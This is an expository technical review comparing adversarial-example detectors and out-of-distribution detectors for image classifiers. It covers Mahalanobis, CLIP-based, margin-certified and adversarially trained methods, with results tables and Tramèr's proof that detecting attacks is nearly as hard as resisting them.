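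Suppose a classifier gives an attacked cat image probabilities of (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) for cat, dog and truck, and gives the simplified copy (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The score is 0.65 + 0.67 + 0.02 = 1.34, out of a maximum of 2. A clean cat image whose probabilities change from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) scores 0.04.

Rounding works because it removes most small changes. With 8 brightness levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart, so a value changed by 8 steps usually rounds to the same level as the original. About 22% of the time it rounds to a neighbouring level instead, which enlarges the change. The method needs only clean images. It fails when the wrong label survives the simplification, and an attacker can make this happen by including the simplification in a strong enough attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues put the method's average detection rate at 50–69%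 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also checks stability, but combines it with other signals. It protects CLIP when CLIP is used as a classifier, labeling an image by finding the closest caption of the form "a photo of a cat". The detector compares the image with 70 other captions about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It reduces the 70 similarities to 43 numbers that describe, among other things, how strongly the image matches each category, whether related captions match it to a similar degree, and how far the pattern departs from that of clean images. To check stability, it repeats the comparison after slightly shifting the image, blurring it and changing its contrast. A small network trained on clean and attacked images then turns the 43 numbers into a score.

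On CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the category measurements alone caught 74.1% of PGD images. Adding the stability measurements raised this to 88.3%, the largest gain from any single group, and the full set caught 92.9%. Unlike the outlier class, the profile also worked well on other attacks. A detector trained only on PGD had AUROCs between 90.1% and 99.8% on four others: the Carlini-Wagner attack, AutoAttack, a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum, and an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. On one of the three datasets, Tiny-ImageNet, the attack labelled AutoAttack was a simpler 20-step substitute.

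These attacks did not try to evade the detector. When attacks did, its average AUROC fell from above 98% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, still about ten points better than the density and distance detectors on the same test. The profile also does not always outperform a simpler score. On Tiny-ImageNet with one version of CLIP, the largest softmax probability alone separated Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 91.7% for the profile. On STL-10, the AUROC was only 58.3% for the largest softmax probability and 97.5% for the profile.

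### Noise in the pixels

A detector that examines only the pixels can protect any classifier. Photographs are mostly smooth, with sharp changes at the edges of objects, while FGSM and PGD add a fine, irregular pattern everywhere. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures the difference with a ratio:

T(x) = (weighted sum of squared brightness gradients) / (sum of squared pixel values).

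"Mimetic" refers to the formulas for the gradients, which are as accurate at the border of the image as inside it. If four pixels in a row all have a value of 100, the differences between neighbours are zero, and so is the ratio. Changing them to 116, 84, 116 and 84 makes every difference 32, and the ratio becomes 3 × 32² / 41,024 = 0.075. Adding 16 to all four would be an equally large change in the L∞ norm but would leave the ratio at zero.

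Corbino illustrated the detector on one test image, a photograph of peppers, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the accuracy of the gradient formula, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth pattern with the same maximum change left T within 1% of its clean value. One image is not enough to estimate an error rate. Photographs of gravel or grass also have fine detail everywhere, so some clean photographs may well have a higher T than the attacked peppers. Corbino notes that an attacker who minimises T can bring it close to its clean value, but then fewer attacks succeed or the attacker needs a larger budget.

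In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) detect the noise by using CLIP to compare the image with ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They use 200 clean images to compute the usual range of each similarity and the direction in which the ten similarities vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction. The detector needs no training on attacked images (hence "zero-shot") and no access to the classifier.

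They tested it on Tiny-ImageNet with seven attacks on each of four classifiers, using a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that have one. The table gives its AUROCs in per cent, alongside those of a standard wavelet method that estimates noise from an image's finest details.

| Classifier attacked | CLIP, average | CLIP, Carlini-Wagner | Wavelet, average | Wavelet, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
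| Wide-ResNet | 92.5 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| ResNet34 | 93.3 | 86.3 | 78.3 | 50.5 |
| DeiT-Small | 92.5 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 50.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.0 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 50.4 |

The wavelet method matched CLIP, at 99.6%, on FGSM images made to fool the Wide-ResNet, but was no better than guessing on Carlini-Wagner images. CLIP also did worst on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes these two attacks make follow the edges of objects and look less like noise. Both attacks also search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which leaves less to detect.

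The method depends on attacked images more than its name suggests. Krakover and colleagues picked the captions by hand, based on results on validation images. The choice matters a great deal, since the caption "A noisy image" did not separate clean from attacked images at all. They also used attacked images to choose how to combine the ten similarities. They did not test an attack designed to evade the detector.

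### Distance to the decision boundary

An attack that changes an image only slightly cannot move it far past the decision boundary it crosses. The detector A²D therefore attacks each incoming image and measures how large a change is needed to flip its label. Images that have already been attacked usually need a smaller change than clean ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later turned this idea into a proof in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

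The proof uses the classifier's margin and its Lipschitz constant. The margin q(x) is the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest outputs. The Lipschitz constant L bounds how much the outputs can change when the image changes. If the image moves by a distance d in the L2 norm, the vector of outputs moves by at most L·d, and the difference between two outputs therefore changes by at most √2·L·d.

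Suppose an attacker changes a cat image x into x′, within an L2 budget of ε, and the classifier labels x′ "dog". Before the attack, the cat output exceeded the dog output by at least q(x). Afterwards, the dog output exceeds the cat output by at least q(x′). The difference has changed by at least q(x) + q(x′), so

q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2·L·ε,  and therefore  q(x′) ≤ √2·L·ε.

A detector that rejects every image with a margin of √2·L·ε or less will reject every successful attack within the budget, whatever method produced it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. The detector needs no attacked images, but it also rejects every clean image with a margin that small.

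That drawback is large. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 images with SortNet, a network built so that L is known. The guaranteed rule caught every attack, and a version that estimates L for each image caught at least 99%. The table gives the false alarm rates of both versions and the share of attacks for which the proof still holds when L is estimated.

| L2 budget ε | False alarms, guaranteed rule | False alarms, estimated L | Attacks covered by the proof, estimated L |
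|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 21.3% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 35.3% | 65.3% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |

Even a budget of 0.1 is very small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by less than half a brightness step. A simpler rule rejects an image if its certified radius, the distance within which its label provably cannot change, is below ε. On SortNet, this rule gave 22.0% false alarms at ε = 0.1. By the paper's formulas, the two rules are the same test, so the guaranteed rule's lower rate of 10.5% probably comes from a tighter constant in the calculation.

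For ordinary networks nobody knows a useful value of L, so the detector has to estimate it. The simpler of the two estimated versions runs ten attack steps on the incoming image, within ε, and estimates L from the fall in the margin. When this estimate goes into the formula, most terms cancel, and the detector simply rejects the image if the ten steps change its label. This makes sense because every successful adversarial image lies within ε of its original, which the network labels differently. But the test also rejects any clean image whose label a small attack can change. On a standard CIFAR-10 network it caught every attack, with false alarm rates of 29.5% at ε = 0.1 and 92.7% at ε = 0.5. Adversarial training reduced the rate at ε = 0.5 to 29.8%.

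Results were better on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. At ε = 0.1, the more elaborate version, which also searches for a nearby point with a high margin, caught all attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.6%, while A²D caught 89.5% with a rate of 11.2%. At ε = 1.0, the elaborate version caught more attacks than A²D (99.3% against 93.1%) but had more false alarms (26.6% against 11.2%). On the standard CIFAR-10 network, its false alarm rate was 90.5% under the L∞ norm at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

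Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade their detectors by making the margin of the wrong class as large as possible. It never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet at most 2.8% of images both fooled the classifier and got past a detector. The share of attacks covered by the proof varied more. For the simpler version on the standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, it fell from 76.4% to 9.0% under the new attack, then rose to 98.0% with a more cautious estimate of L. Checking whether the proof covers a particular image also requires the clean original, which testers have but operators don't. So when L is estimated, the certificate can describe results on a test set but can't guarantee an individual decision. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks larger than ε, which may produce a wide margin.

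### How the design problem differs from OOD detection

The margin guarantee is possible because every adversarial image lies within ε of a clean original, which limits how confident the classifier can be in the wrong label. A photograph of a house number has no such original among CIFAR-10 images, so the proof does not limit its margin. OOD detectors don't need examples of an attack because nobody has altered the photograph to evade them.

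| | OOD detector | Detector of adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Weak or unusual evidence for every known class | A side effect of the attack, such as pixel noise, misplaced features, an unstable label or a small margin |
| Training data | In-distribution images, sometimes with example outliers | Usually clean and attacked images; some designs need only clean ones |
| Dependence on the attack | None in standard tests, where results depend on the source of the OOD images | Strong; results change with the method, norm and budget, and with the attacker's knowledge of the detector |
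| Required guarantee | Few errors on average over the images the system is likely to receive | No change within the budget that produces a wrong label and gets past the detector |

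## Using one detector for both tasks

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues is the strongest candidate for detecting both adversarial and OOD images. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, a distance that an attack and an unfamiliar object might both increase. In the original tests, it detected OOD images better than ODIN in all 18 pairings of network and dataset, and attacks better than LID in 23 of 24 comparisons. However, it had been tuned for those tests on the same kind of image it was then used to detect.

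### The Mahalanobis detector

The detector starts with a trained classifier and computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c. It also computes one covariance matrix, S, which describes how features vary around their class averages and is the same for every class. The score is

M(x) = max_c [ −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) ],

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little.

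Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. Cat images average (0, 0) and dog images average (6, 0). A clean cat image at (1, 0) has a squared distance of 1²/4 = 0.25 from the cat average and 5²/4 = 6.25 from the dog average. An image of a street number at (1, 2) differs from the cat image only in the second feature, which adds 2²/0.25 = 16 to both distances, making them 16.25 and 22.25.

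If the features of each class follow a bell curve with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the softmax form and depend only on the difference between the distances. That difference is 6 for both images, so both get a 95% probability of being a cat. The Mahalanobis score keeps the 16 that cancels out of the probabilities, so it ranks the street number as far more unusual.

Lee and colleagues take this link as a reason to expect a softmax classifier's features to follow bell curves. The link doesn't prove this, because a softmax classifier's features can have any distribution. So they also tried labelling each image by its nearest class, which was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

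The full detector has two additions. One changes the image slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises M:

x̂ = x + η · sign(∇ₓM(x)).

The other computes a separate score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ of the network and adds them up with weights α_ℓ:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x̂_ℓ).

Logistic regression, a simple model that learns to separate two groups of examples, sets the weights. Using several layers helps because the last one is often not the best for detection. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, features from earlier layers separated TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool images from clean ones better than features from the last layer did.

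Much of the detector's success comes from these additions. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the distance alone detected 54.5% of SVHN images, compared with 86.6% for ODIN. The detector's rate rose to 92.3% with only the change to the image, 91.5% with only the combination of layers, and 96.4% with both.

### The images that tuned it

The logistic regression needs examples of abnormal images, and these differed between the two tasks, so the two sets of results come from one formula with different weights. For the main OOD results, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the OOD set they were testing. For the main results on attacks, they trained the detector on images from the attack they were testing, using 10% of the test set.

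They also tuned the detector on FGSM images alone, which comes closer to testing a single detector on everything. The table gives the AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet under both kinds of tuning.

| Images to detect | CIFAR-10, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-10, tuned on FGSM | CIFAR-100, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-100, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.1 | 95.5 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
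| LSUN | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 82.3 |
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 91.0 |

On CIFAR-10, tuning on FGSM alone worked well for everything except DeepFool. This result is the best evidence that one detector can do both tasks. On CIFAR-100, the detector still identified attacks but became much worse at identifying OOD images. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the share of SVHN images it identified as OOD fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

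Lee and colleagues write that their detector, tuned on FGSM adversarial images, outperforms even a version of ODIN tuned on OOD images. Their detector caught a larger share of OOD images in 15 of the 18 pairings. SVHN was the OOD set in the other three.

### Unusual images and wrong labels

*GIT* reported an AUROC of 77.5% for the FGSM-tuned Mahalanobis detector on FGSM images, far below the 99.9% in the original paper, although both tests used a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The results probably differ because *GIT* counts failed attacks as normal images and sets the strength of each attack so that half of the attempts fail. A detector that responds to altered pixels would flag both successful and failed attacks, so it would score well in the original test and poorly in the later one.

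The two-feature example shows why a distance-based detector can miss a wrong label. An attack that moves a cat image from (2.9, 0) to (3.1, 0) makes dog the nearest class, but the squared distance to the nearest class stays at 2.10. *GIT* gives the same explanation, that distance-based detectors can identify images far from the training data but not which side of a decision boundary an image is on.

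The choice of what counts as normal also affects the detector's weights, and therefore how well it detects OOD images. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and TinyImageNet as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.8% after FGSM tuning. *GIT* reported 10.7% for the same pairing, which means the detector usually ranked the OOD image as more normal than the CIFAR-10 image. *GIT*'s logistic regression had learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and the weights that do this best may be useless for OOD images.

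*GIT* proposes a detector that looks for wrong labels directly. It makes simplified copies of the image with three noise filters and an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images. To measure how strongly the classifier's response to each copy contradicts the original label, it computes the cross-entropy loss of the copy with the original label as the target, takes the gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, and records the size of that gradient at each layer. If an attacked image of a cat is labelled "dog" and its smoothed copy looks like a cat again, the gradients are large. Logistic regressions combine the measurements into one score.

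After training on FGSM alone, this detector had AUROCs between 94.4% and 98.7% on the four attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Its AUROCs were lower on OOD images, at 76.4% on SVHN and about 88% on TinyImageNet and LSUN. Smoothing can remove an attack's noise, but it cannot make an OOD image belong to a CIFAR-10 class, so the detector may have no contradiction to measure.

More varied training data helped. When the detector for the DenseNet trained on every kind of bad input in the test, including the OOD sets, its AUROC rose from 73.9% to 81.3% on SVHN and from 85.4% to 91.1% on LSUN, and barely changed on attacks. When it trained only on clean images, some of which the classifier had mislabelled, its AUROC on DeepFool images was 17.0%. *GIT* concludes that a joint detector should train on examples from each category.

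Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, use the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images, machine-written text, factual errors by language models, and watermarks. Because a few corrupted examples can distort the ordinary averages and covariance, they use estimates that ignore the most extreme examples or individual feature values. They also let each class have its own covariance. The tasks do not include OOD images, and the framework trains a classifier on the distance scores of normal and abnormal examples. "Unified" in the title refers to a shared way of computing scores rather than a single detector that works on everything.

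### What OOD detectors do with attacked images

Testing detectors built only for OOD images on adversarial images is another way to see how much the two tasks have in common. Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR classifiers using PGD with 10 steps and an L∞ budget of 1/255, and counted how many of the attacked images each OOD detector flagged. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of clean images. The table also gives the classifier's accuracy under an attack with the same settings. All figures are percentages.

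| Training and score | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-100: flagged | CIFAR-100: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | 10.8 | 25.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary, ODIN | 4.0 | 25.4 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 7.1 | 25.4 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 12.2 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Outlier exposure, ODIN | 13.0 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
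| Adversarial training, softmax | 7.7 | 84.8 | 3.1 | 54.6 |
| Adversarial training with clean outliers, softmax | 11.2 | 78.6 | 8.1 | 53.0 |
| ALOE, softmax | 8.9 | 84.0 | 7.3 | 56.0 |
| ALOE, ODIN | 8.7 | 84.0 | 7.1 | 56.0 |

No detector flagged more than 13% of the attacked images. This matters less for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which still labelled most of the images correctly. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 74.6% of the attacked images, and its softmax detector flagged only 10.8%. At least 63.8% of the images therefore got past the detector with a wrong label.

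Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors with larger attack budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that changes one small square of the image with no limit on the size of the change. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with one or more detectors from each main family. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images. The relative Mahalanobis score is an image's distance to each class minus its distance to the training data as a whole.

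| Detector | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: FGSM | ImageNet: DeepFool | ImageNet: square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 43.6 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 70.5 | 60.8 | 22.2 |
| Energy | 39.6 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 10.6 |
| SCALE | 34.5 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 0.2 | 66.3 | 57.8 | 6.9 |
| KNN | 69.2 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 | 48.4 |
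| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 90.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% for PGD. They ranked nearly every attacked image as more normal than nearly every clean one, as expected if PGD keeps strengthening the evidence for a wrong class. An operator could instead reject images with unusually high scores, but that rule would do worse than guessing on FGSM and DeepFool. An attacker could also evade it by stopping PGD while the score was still in the normal range.

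The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect on PGD and no better than guessing on DeepFool. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget and can push the features far from every class, but DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the distance to the nearest class may hardly have changed. No detector exceeded 65.5% for DeepFool on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to do well on either natural shifts or attacks, but rarely on both.

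### Three problems called robust OOD detection

Papers use terms like "robust OOD detection" for three problems, which differ in the attacker's goal and in what the detector should do.

| Problem | Input | Attacker's aim | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks | Perturbed cat that the classifier labels "dog" | Change the label | Reject |
| Rejecting perturbed outliers | Perturbed street number | Get it past the detector | Reject |
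| Accepting perturbed known classes | Perturbed cat | Make the detector reject it | Accept |

Lorenz and colleagues study the detection of attacks. Chen and colleagues want a detector that rejects perturbed outliers and accepts perturbed known classes.

To solve both problems involving the perturbed cat image, a detector would have to determine whether the classifier's label is wrong. If it can't, accepting the image is safe only if the classifier still labels it correctly.

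A detector that withstands images made to fool the classifier may still fail against an attack on its own score. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested an earlier defence called OSAD on CIFAR-10 by attacking either its classifier or its detector. Attacking the classifier reduced its accuracy to 41.9%, but the detector's AUROC for separating known classes from outliers was still 81.3%, close to its 82.7% on clean images. Attacking the detector reduced that AUROC to 54.4% and left the classifier's accuracy at 77.7%.

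### Training the detector against attacks

Chen and colleagues attack a softmax detector using PGD. The attack pushes a known-class image's class probabilities towards an even spread, so that the detector rejects it, and an outlier's towards a single class, so that the detector accepts it. Attacking both kinds of image with a budget of just 1/255 reduced the softmax detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 10.3%. Outlier exposure fell from 98.5% to 25.1%, and the Mahalanobis detector from 88.5% to 32.5%.

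ALOE combines adversarial training with outlier exposure. For known-class images x with labels y, outliers o, and changes δ within the budget ε, it minimises

average of max_δ [ −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average of max_δ [ −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(o + δ) ].

The part before the plus sign trains the network to correctly classify the worst perturbed version of each known-class image. The rest trains it to have low confidence on the worst perturbed version of each outlier. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

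Under the same attack at 1/255, ALOE had an AUROC of 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.4% for adversarial training with clean outliers and 66.7% for adversarial training without outliers, so perturbing the outliers during training helped considerably. ALOE's accuracy on clean images was 93.9%, close to the ordinary network's 94.1%. The gains were smaller on harder tests, with an AUROC under attack of 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and 75.5% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255.

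Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that a budget of 1/255 is too small, because changes of 8/255 also leave the content of an image intact. They propose ATD, which trains a separate network D, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image is in-distribution. D does not receive the pixels. It receives features from a classifier that has already had adversarial training, because these features change less under attack. D trains on three sources:

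- features of known-class images, attacked to lower D's output
- features of real outliers, attacked to raise D's output
- artificial features from a generator, a network that learns to produce features D will accept

The real outliers were photographs of food. The generator supplies a wider range of outliers than any one dataset, and its features don't need to be attacked further because it already makes them to fool the discriminator, D.

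The table gives AUROCs in per cent at an L∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over eight OOD sets. The vision transformer had no adversarial training. HAT is a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on clean images. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: known classes attacked | CIFAR-10: outliers attacked | CIFAR-10: both attacked | CIFAR-100: both attacked |
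|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 26.3 |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 | 12.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 | 55.3 |

ATD was the only method tested that did better than guessing when both known-class images and outliers were attacked. The attack on ATD used 100 steps and the attacks on the other methods used 10, so the comparison probably understates ATD's lead. Even so, its AUROC of 69.3% means that it ranks an attacked outlier as more normal than an attacked known-class image about three times in ten. The attack was PGD with a single random start, which is a fairly weak test by current standards, and a stronger attack might lower the AUROC.

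Adversarial training can make detection worse on images that have not been attacked. Botschen (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, cites work by Song and colleagues that found such a trade-off. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the softmax detector's AUROC from 91.6% to 87.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and clean outliers. Adding outliers to the training removed this drop. Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, still describe robustness to attack as an unsolved problem for OOD detectors, partly because training outliers cannot represent every input a detector might receive.

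### Facts and definitions

Many OOD detectors accept most of the images that PGD has altered to fool a classifier. Chen and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, while Lorenz and colleagues consider it a failure. They mostly agree on the facts and differ largely because they mean different things by "distribution".

Chen and colleagues assume in their problem statement that a harmless perturbation leaves an image in its distribution, so no experiment could refute this assumption. Lorenz and colleagues also describe attacked images as altered versions of in-distribution images, but they treat them as a covariate shift that a detector should catch.

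The flagging rates that Chen and colleagues cite are ambiguous evidence for their view. If attacked images followed the same statistical distribution as clean ones, each detector would flag about 5% of them. On CIFAR-100, the softmax detector flagged 0.06% because the attack had made the classifier unusually confident. The attacked images' scores therefore differ from those of clean images, but in the direction that the detector treats as normal. The OSAD result supports Chen and colleagues' view better, because known-class images altered to fool the classifier still looked more normal than outliers.

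Some of the disagreement comes from conflicting test results. Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.9% for the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM images, while Lorenz and colleagues measured 79.2%, both with ResNets on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues had trained the detector's layer weights on FGSM images, which probably explains much of the gap, though the attack settings may also have differed. The results also depend on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, the detector flagged PGD images only slightly more often than clean ones, but at 8/255 its AUROC was 84.5%.

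## Why detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial images is nearly equivalent to classifying them robustly, even though detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, without working out the right label. A detector that works against every change up to a distance ε can be turned, with no further training, into a classifier that resists every change up to ε/2. The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, but the proof lets readers check detection papers against the better-tested results on classifiers.

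Suppose one paper reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and another reports 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most readers would doubt the first paper. The theorem shows that the detection result implies the classifier result, apart from the computation required, so the detection result deserves the same doubt.

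### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the theorem, a detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and never gives a wrong label to any image within ε of x. The new classifier handles an image x′, which may have been attacked, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts x′, output its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for an image u that the detector accepts, and output the label of u.
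3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

For example, if images are points on a line, a clean cat image could be at 0, with ε = 4. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "cat" and rejects everything else between −4 and 4. An attacker with a budget of 2 moves the image to 2, where the detector rejects it. The search covers 0 to 4, finds accepted images only between 0 and 1, and outputs "cat".

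The proof takes any clean image x with label y on which the detector is robust at ε, and any x′ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x′, it gives the label y, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Whatever image u the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

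The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so it also labels u as y. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is also at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives. The argument fails for attacks larger than ε/2, because the search could then reach images more than ε from x, where the detector may accept a wrong label.

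Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender encodes one bit as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword. It would decode 001 as 000, which is wrong if the sender sent 111 and two digits flipped. In Tramèr's comparison, the clean image is the codeword and the attacked image is the corrupted message.

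Correcting a three-digit message takes a moment, but for a CIFAR-10 image, the search covers a region with 3,072 dimensions, and a neural network's output determines which points in it are acceptable. No known method can search such a region reliably in a reasonable time.

Some known limits on robust classifiers also carry over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By the theorem, a detector with high clean accuracy must then do badly at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives ε/2 here, apparently by mistake, since a classifier at ε comes from a detector at 2ε.)

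### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs this classifier on an image and searches for any other image within ε/2 of it that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects the original image.

Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean image x at ε/2, and an attacker finds an image x′ within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Since the detector accepted x′, the classifier gives that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x′. The image halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to give it both the right label and the wrong one, which is impossible.

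This detector also rejects every clean image that is within ε/2 of an image with a different label. Its clean accuracy therefore falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, whereas turning a detector into a classifier does not reduce clean accuracy.

The factor of two also appears in the margin rule of Zhang and colleagues. Their inequality, q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2·L·ε, means that a clean image and a successful attack on it cannot both have margins above half of √2·L·ε. Rejecting every image with a margin up to that value would be enough for robust accuracy with detection, which already counts an image as lost if the detector rejects its clean version. Zhang and colleagues use the full threshold because they also want to catch attacks on such images. On SortNet with an L2 budget of 1.0, halving the threshold would reduce false alarms from 95.0% to 58.5%, the rate they report for a budget of 0.5.

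### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr used them to calculate a minimum robust accuracy with detection. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results alongside the highest robust accuracy Tramèr knew of for a classifier at half the detector's budget.

| Designers of the detector | Detector's budget | Robust accuracy with detection | Half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
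|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
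| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 13/255 | 44% |

If Miller and colleagues' detector were as good as reported, it would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Across CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet, the reported results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a more robust classifier than any then known. None of the papers mentioned this. Tramèr compares the omission to one of Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a false mathematical breakthrough, which is that the method would prove something much stronger that the paper never discusses.

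The 12 cases vary in how strongly they suggest a mistake. One ImageNet detector's results implied a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, which is too small a gap to suggest one. At the other extreme, Raghuram and colleagues reported MNIST results that implied a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another. The classifiers are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because their designers may not have trained them for these budgets and better ones might have been possible.

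Most of the papers tested their detectors on fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held for every attack. According to Tramèr, many early detectors failed once attackers adapted to them.

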